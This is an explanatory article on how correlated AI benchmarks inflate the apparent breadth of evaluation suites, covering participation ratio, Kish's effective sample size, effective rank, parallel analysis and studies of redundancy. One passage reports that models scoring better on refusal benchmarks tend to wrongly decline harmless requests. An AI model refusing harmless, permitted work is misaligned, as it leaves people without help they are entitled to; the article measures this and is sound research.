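# Measuring the effective diversity of AI evaluation suites

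## Why can a large set of tests be less varied than it looks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to measure what their models can do and to compare them with rival models. One benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, so developers usually run a collection of them, called an evaluation suite, and report the results together, often as a single average. Readers easily mistake a suite's size for breadth and count forty benchmarks as forty separate pieces of evidence.

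Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Two tests overlap to the extent that results on one can be predicted from results on the other. Researchers summarise the overlap in a whole suite as an effective number of tests, which is the number of unrelated tests that would provide as much information as the suite, by a stated measure. This number depends on which models took the tests as well as on the tests themselves, and a low value does not prove that the tests require the same ability.

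The problem is much older than AI. Psychologists who gave people sets of mental tests noticed that those who did well on one test tended to do well on very different ones, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general intelligence to explain this. Surveys have a similar problem because people in one village tend to give similar answers. A thousand interviews in twenty villages therefore provide less information about a country than a thousand spread across it, so statisticians calculate an effective sample size, which is smaller than the number of interviews. An effective number of tests applies the same idea to an evaluation suite.

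### The score matrix

Any analysis of overlap starts from a score matrix, a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. In a finer analysis, the columns are items, the individual questions or tasks inside a benchmark. Here is an invented score matrix with five models and four benchmarks. The Instructions benchmark measures whether a model follows requests about the form of its answer.

| Model | Algebra | Physics | Law | Instructions | Average of the four | Average with the first three merged |
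|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 95 | 65 | 77.5 | 73.3 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 85 | 35 | 62.5 | 53.3 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 75 | 55 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 65 | 75 | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| E | 50 | 20 | 55 | 45 | 42.5 | 43.3 |

Algebra, Physics and Law differ in difficulty but rank the models identically, from A down to E. The Instructions test ranks D first and B last. The plain average follows the first three tests because they hold three quarters of the weight. If all three measure the same ability, the average counts it three times and instruction following once. Merging the three columns into one before averaging weights the two orderings equally, which moves B from second place to fourth and D from fourth to second. Neither ranking is the correct one, since someone who needs a model for technical and legal work may well want more weight on the first three columns. But in the plain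 average, that weight comes from the number of similar tests that happened to be in the suite, not from anyone's choice.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The calculation replaces each score with the model's rank on that test, takes the difference between each model's two ranks, and adds up the squares of the differences. For *n* models without ties, the coefficient is 1 minus six times that sum, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1). Each model has the same rank on Algebra as on Physics, so the sum is zero and the coefficient is 1. Between Algebra and Instructions, the ranks differ by 1, 3, 0, 3 and 1. The squares add up to 20, so the coefficient is 1 − 120/120, or 0.

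Rank correlation uses only the order of the models' scores on each test, so the 30-point gap in difficulty between Algebra and Physics does not affect it. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) chose it for this reason in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, which compared 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic skills whose mean scores ranged from 30 to 82 points. The drawback is that a half-point lead counts as much as a thirty-point lead, so chance reversals between closely matched models can make two tests look less alike than they are.

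Forty benchmarks form 780 pairs, too many to read one by one, so analysts condense them with principal component analysis. They first rescale each test's scores to the same mean and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures. After rescaling, each test contributes one unit of variation, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

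In the invented table, the first component combines Algebra, Physics and Law equally and has an eigenvalue of 3. The second is Instructions alone, with an eigenvalue of 1. These two components account for every difference between the models, so the other two eigenvalues are zero. If the four tests were unrelated, all four eigenvalues would be 1. Formulas for an effective number turn a list of eigenvalues into a single figure.

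Real matrices are messier than the invented table, but some come close to it. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking built on six benchmarks. The first component captured 75.6% of the variation, almost exactly the share in the invented table. But a component is only a pattern in the scores, which could come from one general ability or from several abilities that developers happen to improve together.

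### Different questions, same ranking

A suite's content diversity is how much its tasks differ in what they ask, while its discriminative diversity is how differently they separate one model from another. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both ideas to try to shrink benchmarks without changing their results. For any two questions, it calculates text redundancy, the similarity of their wording and meaning as represented by a language-processing model, and ranking redundancy, the correlation between models' results on the two questions.

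MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has high content diversity and low discriminative diversity. Its questions cover 14 subjects, including biology, economics and computer science, but models rank in nearly the same order in each. Sha and Zhao found an average rank correlation of 0.95 between subjects, and 0.99 between mathematics and physics. They attribute this to a single ability, general knowledge retrieval. The correlations alone don't establish that explanation, because they would look the same if the models with the most training had learned more of everything.

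Sha and Zhao examined the opposite case using BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks. They drew 100 tasks that all use one software library, pandas, and calculated an effective number of about 18. A sample of 100 tasks spread over seven libraries gave about 19, so narrowing the topic barely reduced the effective number. When they instead picked the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures across the models, the number fell to about 10.

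The absolute figures are too high. The same formula gives 29 for the full benchmark, but only 8 components were larger than those in randomly shuffled data. The comparison between samples is therefore more informative than the figures themselves, though it doesn't explain why two pandas tasks separate models so differently. Shared libraries, difficulty and solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variation in the correlations between tasks. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to the logic each task demands, but some of it may be noise, since each cell in the matrix records only a pass or a fail.

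Many other benchmarks also differ more in their text than in how models score on them. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared 89 benchmarks on 32 models. Text similarity between benchmarks was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, on a scale where identical texts score 1, but model scores were highly correlated for almost all pairs of benchmarks.

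### What hidden overlap weakens

A suite with many benchmarks can cover fewer abilities than its size suggests, because results on different benchmarks are often correlated. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a simple check of this on 54 benchmarks, many of them for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in steps. The check starts with the benchmark least correlated with the rest and repeatedly adds the one least correlated with those already chosen. After 12 selections, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with one already in the set. The 0.7 cut-off is a convention. Two rankings with that correlation share about half their variation, so the other 42 benchmarks add some breadth, but much less than their number suggests.

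Overlap can also make an average rank models unfairly. Of the 12 benchmarks that Navasardyan and Davtyan studied, two test pointing (marking a place in an image) and one tests spatial reasoning over video. An equally weighted average therefore counts pointing twice as much as spatial reasoning over video. When the researchers replaced each of the two most similar pairs of benchmarks with a single mean score, 22 of 51 models moved three or more places in the ranking. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places.

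A system that passes many tests may still not be robust, because the tests may all miss the same flaw. Suppose a system has a dangerous flaw and each of five tests has an even chance of exposing it. If the tests succeed and fail independently, all five miss the flaw one time in 32. If they all expose it in exactly the same circumstances, all five miss it half the time. A record of five passes doesn't show which of these situations applies.

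### When tests ought to agree

Overlap is not a fault in itself, because averaging several tests of the same ability reduces noise. This noise comes from the choice of questions or from randomness in the model's answers. If chance typically shifts each score by 6 points, it shifts the mean of three equally good tests of one ability by only about 3.5 points, provided the errors are independent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that benchmarks, like survey questions, each have their own errors, which can be overcome by combining many measurements. A narrow test should also be internally consistent. Sha and Zhao consider it a strength of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, that nearly all its parts rank models the same way.

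Whether to run an overlapping test and how much weight to give it are separate decisions. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) examines both using 148 benchmarks with scores that developers had published. Lin and Lin ranked models first on a selected list of ten benchmarks and then on the full pool, and checked each ranking against benchmarks they had held back. The average rank correlation with the held-back benchmarks rose from 0.804 to 0.840 with equal weights, and to 0.839 with a scheme that gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. The extra tests therefore improved prediction, but the weighting scheme made no real difference to it. The scheme did make rankings more stable when Lin and Lin entered existing benchmarks several times, with models moving by 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 under equal weights.

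In Kearns's example, MATH and FrontierMath both aim to measure mathematical skill, so a model that does well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a history quiz, they are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same skill convergent validity, and weaker agreement between tests of different skills discriminant validity.

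Campbell and Fiske's classic paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), asks test designers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly, and more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

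Their best-known example of failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. The mental-states part correlated more strongly, at 0.47, with an ordinary vocabulary test. These results gave no support for treating social intelligence, as this test measured it, as a separate trait.

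Campbell and Fiske insisted on using different methods, which guards against agreement that comes from the method rather than the trait being measured. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy and honesty ratings agreed because they shared a method. Averaging more such ratings would not have removed the shared error, since only independent errors cancel out.

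*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks after checking for unreliable rankings. Benchmarks of reasoning correlated with benchmarks of knowledge about as strongly as with each other, so the two labels failed the discriminant test. However, the analysis did not first remove overall differences in strength between models, which raise correlations between all benchmarks. In a regression limited to benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, sharing an answer and scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

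Scores on one pair of closely related concepts did diverge. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did better on the first tended to do worse on the second. Researchers had introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch the excessive caution that refusal benchmarks reward.

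## How is an effective number of tests calculated?

Most methods calculate the effective number from the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between each pair of tests. A suite of *k* tests counts as one test if a single principal component captures all the variation, and as *k* unrelated tests if *k* components capture equal amounts. Real suites fall between these extremes, where the common formulas give different results.

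### The participation ratio

To calculate the participation ratio, divide each eigenvalue by *k* so that the shares add up to one, square the shares, add up the squares and take the reciprocal. For eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ, this comes to

*k*² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²).

The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two units of variation, picked independently at random, belong to the same component. With *n* equal components, that chance is 1/*n*, so its reciprocal is *n*. When the components are unequal, the reciprocal is the number of equal components that would give the same chance.

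The invented table of four benchmarks had eigenvalues of 3, 1, 0 and 0, so its participation ratio is 16/10, or 1.6. The table contains two unrelated orderings of the models, but the ratio is below 2 because one of them accounts for three quarters of the variation.

The same figure can be worked out without eigenvalues, because their squares add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix. The *k* entries on the diagonal are each 1, since every test correlates perfectly with itself. The other *k*(*k* − 1) entries are the correlations between different tests. If these all equal *r*, the total is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*², and the participation ratio becomes

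*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²).

If the correlations differ, the formula still holds exactly with the mean of their squares in place of *r*².

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, the formula gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.64), or 1.48. The eigenvalues give the same answer. The first is 8.2 and the other nine are 0.2 each, so their squares add up to 67.6, and 100/67.6 is 1.48. Doubling the suite to twenty such tests raises the effective number only to 1.52. It stays below 1/*r*², which is 1.56, no matter how many more such tests the suite includes.

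The formula squares the correlations, so a negative correlation lowers the count as much as a positive one of the same size. This fits the definition of overlap, because a test that reliably ranks models in the reverse order of another test is as predictable from it as one that ranks them in the same order.

The count can also fall when a suite gains a test. Two unrelated tests have a participation ratio of 2, but adding an exact copy of one of them lowers it to 1.8, because the copy makes the shares less equal even though it removes no information. In a trial by Sha and Zhao, adding one part of MATH to a suite as a separate test lowered the count by 28%.

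On real data, the participation ratio often reflects little more than the size of the first component. If that component's share is *s*, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*s*². For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for agents to resolve, Sha and Zhao report a first share of 34.4%, which caps the ratio at 8.5, and the actual ratio is 7.9. For the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call external software correctly, the first share is 81%, and the cap and the actual ratio are both 1.5. A high ratio therefore means mainly that no single component dominates, which could be because the models differ in many separate abilities or because their results are noisy.

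### Kish's effective sample size

The statistician Leslie Kish devised a similar-looking formula for surveys, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which uses *r* instead of *r*² and measures the precision of an average. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for yes-or-no votes, and the same steps work for any measurements with equally large errors. Suppose each of *k* errors has a variance of 1 and any two errors correlate at *r*. The variance of their mean is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*², which simplifies to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The mean of *n* independent measurements has a variance of 1/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives Kish's formula.

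With ten tests and *r* = 0.8, the result is 10/8.2, or 1.22, and adding more tests would never raise it above 1.25. But this number describes the precision of the tests' average only if 0.8 is the correlation between their errors. Scores on ten benchmarks may correlate at 0.8 because the benchmarks share a flaw or because all ten accurately measure a real difference between models, and the correlations alone don't show which. In the second case, the average is very precise, and an effective number of 1.2 would be badly misleading.

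*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured errors directly. Nine language models from seven families judged how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge at 71.8%.

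The mean and spread of Kohli's correlations imply a participation ratio of about 3.9 for the same panel. Both figures are correct. The judges' errors vary somewhat, but they are mostly in the same direction, so a vote cancels few of them. The two formulas give even more different results when correlations are negative. Two tests whose errors correlate at −0.8 have a participation ratio of 1.2, but their average is as precise as that of ten independent tests, because one test's error mostly offsets the other's.

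Ignoring shared errors can change a conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In one of its comparisons, treating 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers as independent gave a statistically significant result (*z* = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (*z* = 1.52).

### Shannon effective rank

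Another way to turn the shares into a count uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The entropy is the sum of each share times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. The count is *e* raised to the power of the entropy. For *n* equal shares, the entropy is the natural logarithm of *n*, so the count is *n*. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) proposed this count for signal processing.

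In the example of ten tests, the first component has a share of 0.82 and the other nine have 0.02 each. The entropy is 0.87 and the effective rank is 2.38. This is well above the participation ratio of 1.48 because the nine small components contribute about 80% of the entropy but only half a percent of the sum of squares. The effective rank also grows without limit as tests are added, reaching 2.85 with twenty tests and 4.1 with a hundred, although every new test correlates with the others as strongly as before.

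Effective rank also depends on the matrix used to calculate it. Roy and Vetterli defined it on singular values, which for a standardised score matrix are proportional to the square roots of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, so the same ten tests have an effective rank of 7.1 when calculated from their scores and 2.4 when calculated from their correlations. A published effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing which matrix was used.

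Specialists disagree on which count should be the default. Del Giudice's tutorial for psychologists, *Effective Dimensionality* (2020), recommends the Shannon version for general use and the participation ratio for a more conservative estimate. Sha and Zhao prefer the participation ratio for benchmarks because overcounting would give false confidence in a suite's breadth. Their choice seems safer, since measurement noise in benchmark data can produce many small components.

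### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis counts the components whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. This check is necessary because even unrelated tests have unequal eigenvalues when a limited number of models take them. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) uses random matrix theory to show that, for *k* unrelated tests and *n* models, the eigenvalues lie approximately between (1 − √(*k*/*n*))² and (1 + √(*k*/*n*))². With ten tests and 40 models, the range is about 0.25 to 2.25.

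Parallel analysis usually finds the range by simulation. The analyst generates many random score matrices of the same shape as the real one, often by shuffling each test's scores among the models, and calculates the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second largest with the second largest random ones, and so on, counting components until one fails to exceed a chosen cut-off, typically the 95th percentile of the matching random eigenvalues. In *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, Braeken and van Assen call the method the current gold standard among popular ways of counting factors.

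In the example, the first eigenvalue, 8.2, is far above anything chance would produce, and the second, 0.2, is far below the typical second eigenvalue of random data, so parallel analysis finds one factor. The method always gives a whole number, and a factor that barely passes counts the same as a dominant one.

Parallel analysis can miss factors that correlate with each other, as Zopluoglu and Davenport (2017) warn in *A Note on Using Eigenvalues in Dimensionality Assessment*. Suppose five tests measure one ability and five measure another, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.6 between the groups. The first two eigenvalues are 7.2 and 1.2. Random data for 40 models usually have a second eigenvalue larger than 1.2, so parallel analysis would report one factor instead of two. With several thousand models, random eigenvalues stay close to 1, so it would detect the second factor.

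### Choosing between the four

The table shows each measure for tests that all correlate at 0.8.

| Measure | 10 tests | 20 tests | 100 tests | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kish's effective sample size | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 | Precision of an average or vote, if *r* is the correlation between errors |
| Participation ratio | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.55 | Overlap across a whole suite |
| Shannon effective rank | 2.38 | 2.85 | 4.09 | Overlap when small components are well measured |
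| Parallel analysis | 1 | 1 | 1 | Number of components larger than chance |

The differences can be much larger on real data. Del Giudice analysed a personality questionnaire that 617,180 Americans had completed, with 30 scales designed to cover five broad traits. The Shannon count was 17.5 and the participation ratio was 10.8. Scales for the same trait differ from each other, which raises the count, and traits can correlate with each other, which lowers it. As Del Giudice points out, an effective number can be larger than, smaller than or equal to the number of factors, so neither result should be read as an estimate of the number of traits.

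Effective numbers also don't measure how far apart the results are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected metaphors on twelve topics from 15 language models. Time was one of the least varied topics, with 80.5% of responses comparing it to a river. Within each model's responses, metaphors for time had the highest average similarity of the twelve topics but also the highest participation ratio, because the small remaining differences pointed in many directions. The same can happen with a benchmark on which all models score within a point of each other. Standardising the scores gives these small differences the same spread as larger differences on other benchmarks, so the benchmark may appear to add new information.

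### The Vendi score

These counts can also be calculated from similarities other than correlations. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) applies the Shannon formula to any table of similarities in which every element has a similarity of 1 with itself and no eigenvalue is negative. It divides the eigenvalues by the number of elements and uses the results as the shares. The score ranges from 1, when all the elements are identical, to the number of elements, when every pair has a similarity of 0. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) groups the score with other measures of a dataset's variety, most of which also work as effective numbers.

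A Vendi score calculated from the correlations between the ten tests is 2.4, the same as their Shannon effective rank. This score measures discriminative diversity. A Vendi score calculated from similarities between the texts of the tasks would measure content diversity instead.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the score to a family of measures. A number called the order sets how heavily large components count. On a correlation matrix, order 1 is the Shannon effective rank and order 2 is the participation ratio. At infinite order, the score is *k* divided by the largest eigenvalue, which equals Kish's formula when all correlations are equal and positive. A higher order never gives a higher score, which is why the scores in the example go from 2.4 to 1.5 to 1.2. Kohli used the infinite-order version to check the panel of nine judges and got 2.16, close to the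 2.18 from Kish's formula.

The order matters most in large collections with low similarities, such as the texts of the 89 benchmarks that Wu and colleagues compared. If every pair had a similarity of 0.25, near the middle of the range they found, the Vendi score would be 49 and the participation ratio 14. A claim that a suite contains "the equivalent of 49 distinct benchmarks" would depend almost entirely on the choice of formula.

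### Preparing the scores

Before applying any formula, an analyst has to decide whether to rescale the test scores. A correlation matrix rescales them so that every test has the same weight. A covariance matrix gives more weight to tests on which models differ more. Del Giudice recommends correlations when the scales are arbitrary, as they are for most benchmarks. Sha and Zhao use covariances for single pass-or-fail tasks, which gives a task that half the models pass about five times the weight of one that 95% pass.

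Sha and Zhao subtract each task's average pass rate so that differences in difficulty between tasks do not count as variation. When they also subtracted each model's average, to remove differences in overall strength, the participation ratio rose from 7.9 to 30.8 for SWE-bench Verified and from 28.9 to 62.3 for BigCodeBench. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, but the absolute figures depend on which averages the analyst subtracts.

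The type of correlation matters less, at least for whole benchmarks. On 458 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, Wang found a participation ratio of 1.88 with ordinary (Pearson) correlations and 1.70 with rank correlations.

### Random baselines and the size of the matrix

The participation ratio cannot exceed the number of rows or columns in the score matrix, whichever is smaller. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but only 134 agents had attempted it, so its participation ratio of 7.9 could have been at most 134. For GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, Sha and Zhao had results from 3,098 systems but only one score for each of three difficulty levels, so its ratio of 1.2 could not have been higher than 3, however varied the underlying questions were.

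Even completely random results fall short of the ceiling, because unrelated tasks correlate slightly by chance. With *N* models, the squared correlation between two such tasks averages about 1/*N*. Putting that into the formula for the participation ratio of *T* tasks gives approximately

*TN* / (*T* + *N*),

which is the baseline that Sha and Zhao derive from random matrix theory. For SWE-bench Verified it is 105.7, so the observed 7.9 is 7.5% of what random results would produce. For BigCodeBench, with 153 models, the baseline is 134.9 and the observed figure is 21% of it. On all 22 benchmarks they studied, the formula came within 10% of the values from shuffled data.

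Dividing by the baseline makes it easier to compare matrices of different sizes. Sha and Zhao calculated a participation ratio of 6.8 for MMLU-Pro with 47 models and 20.8 with a separate set of 118. The second ratio is three times the first, but the ratios expected by chance are about 47 and 117, so the results are 15% and 18% of their baselines. Most of the apparent gain in diversity therefore came from the larger matrix.

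Dividing by the baseline does not fully remove the effect of size. Sha and Zhao estimate that the count for SWE-bench Verified would level off at 8.4 as more agents attempted it, while the baseline would keep rising. With 500 agents the baseline would be 250, and the benchmark would look more redundant even though its tasks had not changed. All 22 benchmarks fell below the baseline, but this is a weak finding because any benchmark will do so if some models are consistently better than others.

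Small samples lower the count for real tests too. With few models, large eigenvalues tend to come out too large and small ones too small, so the shares look less equal than they are. Del Giudice recommends corrections that bring the eigenvalues closer together, especially when comparing groups of different sizes. Measurement noise raises the count because it weakens correlations.

### Pass/fail data

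Recording only a pass or a fail inflates the count, even without noise. Suppose two tasks require exactly the same ability, but the best half of the models pass one and only the best tenth pass the other. The correlation between their pass/fail results is only 0.33, so the participation ratio is 1.8, even though both tasks measure the same ability.

Sha and Zhao measured this effect in simulated results for 100 models on 500 tasks, generated from between 1 and 20 underlying abilities. The participation ratio ranked the simulations almost correctly by number of abilities, but it overstated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors when there were few abilities. Sha and Zhao found the same inflation in real data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The six benchmark scores had a participation ratio of 1.66. This rose to 2.65 when they converted each score to a pass or fail with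 a pass mark of 30%, and to 2.96 with a pass mark of 40%.

The usual remedy is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each pass or fail reflects an underlying performance that is continuous and normally distributed, and that a model passes when its performance exceeds some threshold. It uses the numbers of models that pass both tasks, only one, or neither to estimate how strongly the underlying performances correlate. In the two-task example, the estimate would be a perfect correlation. Sha and Zhao found that the correction lowered participation ratios by 41% to 51%, to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified and 16 for BigCodeBench. Halving the count may not be enough, since the inflation in their simulations reached a factor of 8. The correction can also produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no real set of scores could yield. Del Giudice advises replacing such a matrix with the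 nearest valid one.

Because of this inflation, Sha and Zhao describe the participation ratio as an upper bound on a benchmark's breadth, which is usually but not always correct. They compared it with parallel analysis on four benchmarks, and it was higher on three, including SWE-bench Verified (7.9 against 4 factors). On the fourth, BFCL, it was 1.5, while parallel analysis found 3 factors. When one component dominates, the participation ratio stays close to 1 even if several smaller components are real.

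### BigCodeBench: from 29 to 8 to 3

BigCodeBench has a participation ratio of 29, one of the highest of the 22 benchmarks, and Sha and Zhao examined how far stricter tests would reduce it. They shuffled the results 100 times, breaking any link between tasks, and used the 95th percentile of the shuffled components as a threshold for the real ones. Eight components exceeded it. The first was 12 times the threshold, but the eighth was only 3% above it, so a slightly different sample of models could easily have changed the count. A separate parallel analysis in the same paper found nine components.

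Sha and Zhao then checked whether the same components appear in different sets of models. They split the models into two random halves, calculated the components in each half, measured how well the two sets matched, and repeated this 50 times. The first component matched well, with an average correlation of 0.86. The second averaged 0.69, and the rest were below 0.5. They conclude that two or three components are reliably reproducible. This is generous, since only the first recurs clearly and the second is marginal. The case for a third comes from a different check, in which three components were enough to reproduce the full ranking of models almost perfectly.

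The components that failed to recur may still reflect real differences between models. Each half contained only about 76 models, which makes small components hard to estimate. The components are also close in size, with the fourth capturing 1.5% of the variation and the ninth 1.2%. Components that similar can blend or swap places from one half to the other.

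## How closely do scores on different benchmarks agree?

Researchers measure agreement between benchmarks in three main ways. They correlate scores on pairs of benchmarks, predict each benchmark's scores from all the others, or use the known scores in a large, incomplete score matrix to predict the missing ones. Correlating pairs is the simplest method, but it can miss overlap, because a benchmark that correlates only moderately with each of ten others may still be almost fully predictable from the ten together.

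### Correlating pairs

The second Open LLM Leaderboard combines BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following instructions). Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation rank a pair of models in opposite orders about one time in twelve. Sha and Zhao also formed seven subgroups of models by family, openness and size, and the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in each.

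Other pairs agree much less, with correlations of 0.50 between MATH and MuSR and 0.32 between IFEval and MuSR. The six benchmarks together have a participation ratio of 1.7, and Sha and Zhao conclude that only 28% of the reported scores carry independent information. Their conclusion is too strong, because smaller components can contain real differences between models while barely affecting the ratio.

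Sha and Zhao also removed one benchmark at a time. Without MMLU-Pro, the participation ratio changed by less than 0.02, which they take as evidence that the other five benchmarks already capture everything it measures. But six tests that all correlated at 0.72 would also have a ratio of about 1.7, and removing any one of them would lower it by only 0.04. A small change is normal in a suite like this, so the correlation of 0.96 is better evidence of overlap. The result for IFEval is more informative. Removing it changed the ratio by 0.30, the largest change for any benchmark, because it correlates least with the others.

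*Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to models that process images as well as text. It looked for overlap between the skills within a benchmark, between its questions, and between benchmarks on the same subject.

To compare skills, Zhang and colleagues used MMBench, which divides image understanding into categories such as reading text and recognising celebrities. Most pairs of skills correlated above 0.6 among the 50 weakest models, but the correlations were noticeably lower among the 50 strongest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong models have mastered the basics and differ on harder tasks. Recognising celebrities, which requires knowledge more than perception, had consistently low correlations with the other skills.

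They drew random samples of questions from each of 18 benchmarks, ranked the models on each sample and compared the result with the ranking on the full benchmark. On average, half the questions or fewer were enough for a correlation of 0.95, so they describe at least half of the questions as redundant. This correlation overstates the overlap, because the full benchmark includes the sample. Even if all the questions were unrelated, scores on half of them would correlate at about 0.71 with scores on the whole. A correlation of 0.95 between a half and the whole implies a correlation of only about 0.8 between the two halves, so the omitted questions would still change the order of many models. Predicting the models' scores, and not just their order, required more than 90% of the questions.

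Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of 37 models on four benchmarks of mathematics with images. Although all four aim to measure the same ability, their correlations were not especially strong, and MathVista's were the weakest. Between 30% and 40% of MathVista's questions are not conventional mathematics, and these include general questions about pictures and charts. When the researchers removed the general questions, MathVista's correlations with the other three benchmarks rose significantly. The correlations rose again when they removed questions about a set of computer-generated scenes. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation alone because they show that changing a benchmark's content changed how closely it agreed with the others.

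The measured agreement also depends on how researchers analyse the scores, including which models they compare and which type of correlation they use. In the multimodal study, the strongest 50 models gave different results from the weakest 50. Among the strongest models, recognising an image's topic and recognising its scene looked fairly independent of other skills when measured by rank correlation, but overlapped with them when measured by ordinary linear correlation. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* (Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) sets out good practice for comparing benchmarks and introduces BenchBench, a software package for doing so consistently.

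### Predicting one benchmark from all the others

Navasardyan and Davtyan used this method in their audit of spatial and robotic benchmarks. They started with an index of 51 benchmarks and 152 models, but most of the score matrix was empty because developers had reported results on different sets of benchmarks. They therefore kept 12 widely reported benchmarks and the 51 models with scores on at least eight of them. They took 405 scores from published results and ran the tests themselves for another 159, which filled 92% of the smaller matrix.

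The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.49. At that level, two benchmarks rank a given pair of models in opposite orders roughly a third of the time. Correlations varied widely. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both use questions about single images, correlated at 0.88, and the two pointing benchmarks, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, at 0.86. The correlation was almost exactly zero between VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning over video, and BLINK, which tests perception across several images.

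Navasardyan and Davtyan used ridge regression to measure how well each benchmark could be replaced by the other 11. This method predicts a score from a weighted sum of other scores and penalises large weights to reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns. They set aside one model, fitted the weights on the rest, predicted its score, and repeated this for every model. They report the held-out R², which is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average.

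The held-out R² ranged from 0.73 for Where2Place to 0.32 for RealWorldQA, a test of spatial questions about everyday scenes, with a median of 0.47. For a typical benchmark in this suite, scores on the other benchmarks did not predict about half of the variation. That half may be a mix of new information and noise. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that separating the two would require repeated runs with different prompts and random seeds, which developers rarely publish.

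The regression may also understate the overlap. RealWorldQA has a rank correlation of 0.76 with ERQA, which tests reasoning and planning for robots. Squaring this gives 0.57, so ERQA alone accounts for more of the variation in RealWorldQA's ranking than all 11 benchmarks together accounted for in its held-out scores. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one uses ranks and the other uses scores. But with 11 predictors and only 42 models that had a RealWorldQA score, even a penalised regression can fit patterns that do not hold for other models, so the held-out values are better read as low estimates.

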